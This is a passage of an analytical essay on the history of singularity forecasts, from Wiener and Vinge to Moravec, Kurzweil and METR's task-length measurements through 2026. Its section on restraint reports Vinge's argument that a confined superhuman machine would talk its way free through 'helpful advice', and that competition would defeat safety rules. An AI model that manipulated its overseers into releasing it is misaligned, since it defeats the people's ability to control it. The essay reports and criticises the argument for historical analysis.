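The American literary scholar Katherine Hayles gives cybernetics a larger part in the story. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), quoted by Bendle, she argues that people today typically believe that "information can circulate unchanged among different material substrates". Once people believe this, intelligence looks like the manipulation of symbols rather than something a living body does in the world, and uploading seems possible. She divides the history into three periods, concerned first with homeostasis (1945 to 1960), then with reflexivity (roughly, theories that include the observer in the system) up to 1985, and now with virtuality.

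Wiener's telegraph passage is good evidence for Hayles's argument. He wrote that there was no absolute distinction between the ways of sending a telegram and the theoretically possible ways of sending a person. But just before that chapter, he also wrote that what matters for action is how much information gets through to trigger something in the receiver, not how much is sent. A trained musician and an untrained listener hear the same sounds, but the untrained listener misses much of the music. On this view, a message has its meaning only for a receiver built in a certain way, so moving a mind to different machinery could change what its memories mean. A 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine likewise finds in Wiener's pattern passage a humanized cybernetics, markedly different from Shannon's or von Neumann's. Clynes and Kline wanted to keep the body and most of its functions.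 Hayles's argument fits Moravec much better than it fits the cyberneticians as a group.

Andrew Pickering, a British sociologist and historian of science, blames transhumanism more and cybernetics less. In *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, a Metanexus essay for a meeting on transhumanism, he argues that the hope of uploading treats one historical idea of the human being, the conscious reasoner of the Enlightenment, as permanent. That hope draws on information theory and AI. The British cyberneticians, by contrast, saw the brain as an organ for acting in a world that can always surprise it, and expected new kinds of self to keep appearing. Grey Walter built robot tortoises that found their way around without a map. Gordon Pask's Musicolour machine turned music into a light show and kept changing its responses, so the performer and the machine had to adapt to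 each other.

Pask and Stafford Beer, a management consultant, tried to get a pond to run a factory. A manager would reward the pond for responses he approved of until he could leave it in charge. Pickering suggests that this too would be a kind of immortality, in which the manager's skill, but not his consciousness, would survive in the pond.

The pond example doesn't show that British cybernetics was much less controlling. A trained pond would still serve the manager's goals, and the project failed, as Pickering says, because Beer and Pask could not get such systems to care about human projects. Ashby, another of Pickering's examples, wanted machines to help solve economic problems. Beer and Pask did differ from conventional engineers in method, since they looked for useful behaviour that already existed in nature instead of designing it in advance.

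Pickering's account of transhumanism is also narrow. He admits that he knew almost nothing about the subject when he was invited, and he treats uploading as if it were all of transhumanism. Vita-More's manifesto rejects the notion of a universal human nature and describes the transhuman as "ever-changing", which is a fair reply to the charge of freezing, though she was not answering Pickering. Moravec's uploads also change, since they rewrite themselves and merge. Pickering still has a point if an uploaded mind stays as it was, but if it changes as much as Moravec expected, it is hard to say who has survived.

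### Wiener's doubts and the transhumanist answer

Wiener called life "an island here and now in a dying world". He thought living things hold off the disorder of the second law of thermodynamics only for a while, in small enclaves. The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the book, quotes Wiener as writing that we are not fighting for a definitive victory in the indefinite future, and that the greatest possible victory is "to be, to continue to be, and to have been". Wiener considered this view tragic but not defeatist.

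In 1947 Wiener also raised a more immediate worry, that the new science was adding to the concentration of power. He wrote that it might help people understand society, but he had only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm. In a preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he observed that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

The Extropians took their name from the opposite of entropy, and More promised progress without limit in his article. Vita-More was blunter. Just after calling transhumanists neo-cyberneticists, she wrote that they have no interest in "self-defeating thinking or entropy". Entropy was the part of Wiener's thinking that mattered most to him, and she set it aside while keeping his title.

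Later physics partly supports the optimists. Heims cites the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine, who showed that systems far from equilibrium can become more orderly on their own. Order may therefore be more common, and less of a struggle, than Wiener supposed. But such systems need a constant supply of energy from outside, so Prigogine's work does not support the idea of endless progress.

It also has no bearing on who would hold the power. Bendle complains that More writes "we" as if he meant all humanity, but really speaks for a small, rich minority. Vita-More's manifesto answers this kind of criticism with a list of rights, including each person's right to own his or her body and never to be coerced into enhancement. Those rights would protect an astronaut from injections set off by controllers on Earth, but only if someone other than the controllers could enforce them.

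## Forecasts and fiction: Vernor Vinge

Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity", which Ulam had used without mentioning machines cleverer than people, to the intelligence explosion that Good had described without using the word. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He came to the idea partly through a problem in writing fiction, and in 1993 he predicted when the singularity would happen.

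### One page in *Omni*

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had realized that once machines matched human intelligence, people would no longer supply the creative drive behind events, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He published this idea in January 1983, in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a passage in which he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. He expected this to bring a change in human history "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which people would no longer understand the world. Fisher and Severini point out that he wrote that the process leading to this change "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

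In 1983 Vinge compared the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole, and ten years later he wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". Krüger and many others credit him instead with comparing it to the event horizon. As the Long Now Foundation explains, the event horizon is a black hole's outer boundary, while its singularity is the point at the centre.

Physicists' theories still work at a black hole's horizon, although an observer outside gets no news from within, but they fail at its centre. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, which is closer to the centre than to the horizon. The centre is also the better comparison because people living through a technological change would keep getting news of it, even if they could not make sense of it.

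### The novelist's problem

In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. He then wanted to write about a human with the same kind of link. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned him down: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A novelist can portray a very fast thinker by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, but the reply will still be one that the novelist could think of. In *Omni*, Vinge extended this problem to all of science fiction. He argued that if minds greater than ours are coming soon, nobody can write a realistic story about an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needs a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

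His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) gets round this by not showing the singularity. Its characters have spent long periods inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stops, and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. About 300 survivors gather some fifty million years later, and a detective among them investigates a murder. Those who entered their bobbles last have much better machines than those who entered only a few years earlier, so the reader can see technology speeding up towards the disappearance. With no witnesses to ask, the survivors argue about whether aliens or a war killed everybody, or whether humanity turned into something greater.

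The novel shows that the idea is coherent, since a reader can follow a world in which progress accelerates, people disappear, and those left behind cannot work out why. It does not show that any of this is likely, because Vinge chose how fast the machines would improve. His later novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is equally coherent but makes the opposite assumption, taking place thousands of years after computing has stopped improving.

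### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge made his case as a forecast in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA sponsored in Ohio. He said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He gave four ways it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
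- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Having four routes to superhuman intelligence made Vinge more confident that it would arrive, since only one has to succeed. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so their chances of success are not independent.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of hardware described in Moravec's *Mind Children*, but did not show a calculation.

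The dates depend heavily on how much computing a brain does. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in 2007 and the second in 2042. Vinge also expected software to take longer than hardware, with many false starts.

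Nine of the 30 sources listed in Vinge's paper are fiction, including two of his own stories. He credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and quoted Ulam on von Neumann. He also cited critics who had argued against machine minds, including the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. He did not list Wiener, Turing or Ashby. The evidence for the forecast therefore consists of a hardware trend and Good's argument, and neither shows that anyone will know how to write the software.

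### How the human era would end

Vinge thought Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing conclusion. The kind of machine Good described, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected the change to be fast, based on a comparison with evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die. He expected machines that ran such tests even faster to outpace people in the same way, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two.

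The end of the human era could mean extinction, but Vinge thought other outcomes might be worse. Superhuman minds might treat people as people treat animals, or minds of about human ability might do routine work inside larger ones. Even in the best future he could imagine, the human era would end. A mind that never grew could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop", while one that grew would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. Parts of minds could also be copied and merged, so the separate self would no longer be the basis of life.

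Vinge was more hopeful in a 2007 talk, where he suggested that wise machines would keep people as a backup that works without a network. When asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he said "about four hours," according to the Long Now Foundation (2007).

### Why Vinge thought restraint would fail

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument, which made the forecast about human nature rather than machines, was new since 1983, as Fisher and Severini note.

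The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people confine superhuman machines or give them strict rules, and so use their results safely. Vinge answered that a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. A year for the machine would be 32 seconds for them. He also argued that rules would fail, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competitors would choose the dangerous one.

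Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can is a strong claim about the world and could be false, though Krüger calls it a tautology. Many things are possible that nobody does, such as cloning a human being. Competition defeats restraint only if the advantage is large, each side expects the other to go ahead, and neither can check what the other is doing. Biological weapons are a mixed case. The United States gave them up, and a treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept making them. Vinge would have predicted this, though the treaty also had no inspectors. An agreement about AI might be easier to check, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres.

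Fisher and Severini describe a more cautious version of the argument, which Nick Bostrom made in 2009. He held that superhuman intelligence is likely if it is feasible and technical progress continues, and he treated neither condition as certain. Fisher and Severini add that believing in a coming transformation itself puts pressure on people to reach it first. If so, Vinge's argument can help make its own conclusion true, since a government that thinks restraint is hopeless has no reason to try it.

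In 1998 Vinge imagined two states racing to build a superhuman mind, each spying on the other and convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. In the final hours they would take very large risks, which he thought might cause a true extinction event. He also noticed that followers of many successful ideologies describe their goal as good and inevitable, a claim that persuades people whether or not it is true.

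### The case for amplifying people

Vinge thought that even if the singularity could not be prevented, people might still influence how it began. He recommended more work on intelligence amplification, which uses machines to raise human ability instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced people. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

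Vinge proposed that artists and computers could work together more closely, and that teams could use local networks to think better than their members did separately. He also thought people should be able to reach a network without sitting at a desk, as a smartphone now allows. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who had to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, he wrote, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely.

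Vinge also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer. The world champion Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs. The programs then improved so much that the human partner added almost nothing. This suggests that amplification works only while each partner can do something the other can't, which may stop being true as the machine improves.

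Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but admitted that he had not. Enhanced individuals could form "a rather sinister elite". People have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

### Does "unknowable" mean that everything changes?

In an interview quoted by Elon University, Vinge argued that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter machines, which would end the human era. He called this point a singularity because what lies beyond it is "completely unknowable".

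The last step is weak, because being unable to predict something is different from knowing that it will be transformed. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but it will probably be ordinary for the season. Vinge needs a separate reason to expect great change, and the power of superhuman minds gives him one. But if he can infer great change from their power, the future after they appear is not completely unknowable. His paper also describes that future in some detail, including how minds would communicate. And his advice to influence how the singularity begins would be pointless if nobody could tell which beginnings lead to better results.

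Robin Hanson organized a public discussion of Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week email debate followed. Selected posts appear in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In that debate, the programmer Hal Finney took up the popular comparison of people to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, which helps it escape a person trying to catch it. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to them. The example supports only a modest hope, since a butterfly's instincts do not protect it from a pesticide.

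Hanson himself objected that a creature able to reason abstractly can understand greater minds at least in outline. Vinge said he had no decisive answer. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he was willing to defend a milder one, that progress made by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in that. He soon complained, however, that the concept now amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint was fair. The milder claim is much more plausible, but it leaves out how soon the changes will come and how fast, the predictions that had made the idea exciting.

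### A future without a singularity

Vinge never treated the singularity as certain to be possible. In the September 1998 debate, he ranked a very sudden takeoff through a vast number of small connected computers as the most likely scenario. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he told programmers to prepare for several futures rather than accept any "single grand projection". One of his four futures was a collapse in which all the world's computer chips fail.

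Vinge half-seriously proposed a law to explain how progress might stall. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what software can do.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the period that would follow if the singularity failed to arrive the "Age of Failed Dreams". He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was. A nuclear war might destroy humanity. If humanity survived, it might reach a long golden age, or civilization might repeatedly fall and recover, which he thought much more plausible. He recommended settlements in space and research into extending life. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome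 short of catastrophe.

These scenarios are more useful than the 1993 forecast in that Vinge said what people should look for. The table combines signs from his writings between 1993 and 2007.

| What to watch | If a singularity is coming | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| How people make the most powerful programs | They train or breed them | They go on engineering them step by step |
| Large software projects | Some fail | Failures become more and more spectacular |
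| Demand for better chips | It keeps growing | It falls, because nobody can use them well |
| Work | Automation causes lasting unemployment | Jobs move to other sectors |

The first of Vinge's signs has held up well. In 1998 he wrote that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. Neural networks overtook hand-designed programs at recognizing images in 2012, and today's leading AI models are neural networks. Demand for chips has also kept growing.

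The evidence on work is less clear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers who produced the figure named AI only as a possible cause.

### The forecast in December 2026

Critics had begun to call the forecast a failure by 2004, a year before the earliest date Vinge had thought likely for the singularity. In a 2004 talk, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling said that the singularity was an end-of-history notion and, like most of them, was "showing its age". The Long Now Foundation (2004), which reported the talk, added that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible.

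The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The model did well on many professional exams but was not superhuman in general. As most readers would understand it, the forecast was wrong, although on a generous reading the "technological means" already existed in the form of powerful enough computers.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. As of December 2026, AI exceeds people at some of the hardest intellectual work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. But in Epoch AI's tests of ordinary research work, the best models still fell short of its employees. Vinge did not foresee this unevenness. He wrote of machines as either awake or not, and his image of a wall across the future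 does not account for a system that proves famous theorems but cannot reliably identify a study's key finding.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario "AI 2027" all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Vinge's range could easily prove correct. Their main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research, bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than Vinge's hardware trend did, but it covers only one laboratory, and their views have changed a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

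A correct date would not show that Vinge had a reliable method. His range covered 26 years, and its midpoint was about 25 years ahead. Krüger describes a study of 257 predictions about AI in which both experts and amateurs tended to choose a date 15 to 20 years ahead, regardless of when they wrote. With so many forecasts coming due all the time, some will be right by luck. Even if superhuman AI arrives by 2030, that would not settle whether the human era ends shortly afterwards. In its 2027 forecast, the AI Futures Project expects these machines to arrive on schedule unless people deliberately slow their development, a possibility that Vinge's competition argument rules out.

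## Growth curves of computing power: Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge based his range of dates largely on the work of Hans Moravec, who had extended the curve of falling computer prices until it met an estimate of the brain's computing power. Ray Kurzweil later drew dozens of similar curves and claimed that a single law produced them. Through the work of both men, the case for a singularity came to depend on charts of this kind.

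### From chips to brains

In April 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, taking chips from about 64 components to 65,000. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers came to plan around this forecast, known as Moore's law. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes yearly doubling and reports that the law held for more than 50 years, but only the slower version held for roughly that long. If the number had doubled every year, a chip would have had about 70 quadrillion components by 2015, when the largest had between ten and twenty billion.

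Moore's law is about components, so to connect it to intelligence, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second. Extending past trends, Moravec expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s.

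He assumed that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, which he admitted was risky. But if the price of computing halves every 18 months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low moves the date by only five years.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess computers reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so if the winning computer had been ten times weaker, Moravec could have assumed one three-hundredth just as easily.

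Moravec also claimed that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In an online exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Hanson pointed out that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. That sounded absurd in 1998, but a few companies now train the leading models on machines that most researchers could never afford. Moravec thought that earlier AI researchers had made "a giant mistake" by copying only conscious thought. Most intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and requires trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. His description anticipated today's language models, which learn from trillions of words.

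Computer hardware reached the predicted speed on time. A graphics card that went on sale for $2,000 in 2025 performs about 100 trillion simple calculations a second. The card does not think like a person, though, and AI companies train their best models on many thousands of more expensive chips.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated Moore's law as one case of a much older pattern. In his account, each technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. By then, people have a strong reason to look for a successor. Computing went through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before integrated circuits.

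Each new technology starts sooner and improves faster, because engineers build it with tools made possible by the previous one. Kurzweil's contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives the example of computers. People designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas today's computers work out many details of the next generation's design.

Kurzweil also put this feedback into equations. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and a and b constants:

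V = aW and dW/dt = bV, which give dW/dt = abW.

Kurzweil's basic model gives ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending, N, which grows because better computers attract more money. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. If research also speeds up in proportion to spending, then dW/dt = abNW, where W is knowledge and a and b are constants, and the growth rate of knowledge rises along with N. For example, if that rate starts at 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, the rate is 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty. Kurzweil calls this a second level of exponential growth.

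Extrapolating exponential growth has sometimes produced accurate predictions. Kurzweil recalls biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in 15 years, because a year's work had covered only a ten-thousandth of it. If the amount sequenced doubles every year, the whole genome is finished in the fourteenth year, and the Human Genome Project announced in 2003 that it had finished. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with biological insight, which grows much more slowly.

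The law also depends on a successor being available whenever progress in a technology slows. Airliners are a counterexample. They went from propellers to jets and then to Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound but retired in 2003 without a successor, and passengers now fly at about the speed they did in 1960. In computing, Kurzweil expected progress in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and a sixth technology, probably carbon nanotubes, to take over, but the leading AI chips of 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits.

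### Six epochs and a straight line

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended the law to the whole of the past. He divided history into six epochs, each of which uses the information processing of the one before to create the next:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms
2. Biology, with information in DNA
3. Brains, with information in patterns of nerve activity
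4. Technology, with information in the design of hardware and software
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which begins the singularity
6. The spread of intelligence from Earth through the universe, which "wakes up"

Kurzweil's main evidence for continual acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For each milestone, such as the first life, agriculture or the telephone, the chart plots how long ago it happened against how much time passed before the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The milestones fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

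Someone who chooses milestones by looking back from the present can produce such a line without any acceleration. Suppose that one notable event has happened every ten years for the past million years. A historian knows the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline, so he picks one milestone for each tenfold stretch of time:

| Milestone (years ago) | Years to the next milestone | Notable events in that time |
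|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 9 |

On logarithmic axes the five milestones form a straight line, even though events occurred at a constant rate. A historian with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in that year.

Kurzweil argued that his line did not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it does not solve the problem in the example, because the people who made the lists were all looking back from about the same date. Records of population and output show that change has been faster in the last two centuries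 than in the Stone Age, but the chart is poor evidence of how much faster.

The line also conflicts with Kurzweil's own law. If the gap between milestones is always the same fraction of the time before the present, infinitely many milestones must occur before the present. That is hyperbolic growth, and it puts the singularity on the day the chart was drawn. Neither exponential growth nor a singularity in 2045 would produce such a line.

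### Modis and the knee of the curve

Kurzweil writes that technology is approaching "the knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year, its graph looks flat and then steep, but where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If the axis covers a range about 1,000 times larger, the bend appears ten years later.

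An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, and neither does the double exponential that Kurzweil gets by including growth in spending. He accepts this, writing that growth rates will remain finite but that growth will look almost vertical to people without enhanced minds.

The physicist Theodore Modis had combined 13 of the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also used in a chart. Modis argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change" (2002), he fitted both curves to the milestones, preferred the logistic one, and concluded, contrary to Kurzweil, that the rate of change had already peaked. He later added that something at the apparent knee of a logistic curve has only about a hundredfold growth left.

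One of Kurzweil's own parables illustrates this. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner leaves when they cover less than 1% of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. After growing about a hundredfold, the pads have to stop because there is no open water left.

Kurzweil answered such arguments by agreeing that every technology levels off, but he argued that its successor carries on the growth. He accepted that physics sets a final limit to computing, but calculated that it lies trillions of times beyond what a singularity requires. The remaining disagreement is about how soon growth will meet practical obstacles. Past data cannot settle that, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. Modis's forecast is no more secure than Kurzweil's, since Modis relied on similar milestones. Modis's curve also implied that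 we are living roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe.

### Testing the curves against the economy

The economist William Nordhaus measured the growth of computing power in "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" (2007). He found that performance had improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people calculated by hand, and that the trend had broken sharply around the Second World War. Kurzweil describes a smooth acceleration through five technologies since the start of the twentieth century, but Nordhaus's result suggests that much of the acceleration came in one jump, at about the time electronics arrived.

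Faster computers do not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus argued that the effect depends on how well computing can replace other goods and labour. Suppose computing makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 40% a year, adding two percentage points to overall growth. If it can replace most other goods and most labour, its share might rise to 50%, and it would add 20 points. If it cannot, people will spend a shrinking share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth will depend on whatever remains slow and expensive, such as building houses or nursing the sick.

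Nordhaus looked for signs of the first outcome, including a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of the signs were missing, and the few he found were changing so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the necessary level. His data predate the current AI boom, so the result may be out of date. Still, his tests cover economic effects that a chart of chip prices leaves out.

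### Kurzweil's dates in December 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts became more precise over time. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that machines would routinely pass it by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date and added 2045 for the singularity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats both dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his broader version of the 2029 forecast, that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

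The second date has a less definite basis. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated that the computers built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains today. The choice of a billion does not follow from the curve, and choosing a million would have made the date about seven years earlier.

The dates for several of Kurzweil's forecasts have passed. The table compares these forecasts, and his forecast about the Turing test, with what has happened. In 2005 he estimated the brain's power at 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

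| Forecast | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's power | About 2010 | Japan's K computer reached 10^16 in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same power | About 2020 | In 2025, $1,000 bought about a 200th of it |
| Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | About 79 in the United States |
| Displays mostly project images into the eye | 2019 | Most people still use screens |
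| Scientists understand every region of the brain in detail | About 2025 | They do not |
| Machines pass the Turing test | 2029 | In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests |

(Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap in the second row but does not close it.)

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, now looks much better than the forecasts that were supposed to lead up to it. He expected engineers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying how it works. Instead, companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and got the computing power by buying far more chips despite their price. His law did include rising investment, so he was partly right. Some forecasters, including those at the AI Futures Project, now expect human-level AI before 2029, but *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.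 Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that many of the premises behind such warnings are still hotly contested.

### Measuring tasks instead of chips

Moravec and Kurzweil charted computing power and inferred what machines would be able to do. METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its time horizon, is more direct. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

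1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. Each model tries each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

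*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's margin of error for the later model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a model will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, it would take until the middle of 2030.

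METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, so those data showed no sign of a mathematical singularity. The doubling time has since roughly halved, as it would under hyperbolic growth. But METR has also changed its tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks. In the set it used then, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and the rest had estimated times. It is too early to read the faster doubling as evidence of a hyperbola.

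The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few have penalties for mistakes. A long time horizon on such tasks therefore does not show that a model can do a job. But Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers, since a program that could not do self-contained tasks would have little chance with messy ones.

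In METR's November tests, models did much worse on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records from inside AI companies show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This is partly because METR's human testers are new to each task, whereas company researchers know their own projects and work faster.

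Progress on real work has still been quick at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March. But Naam finds that the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

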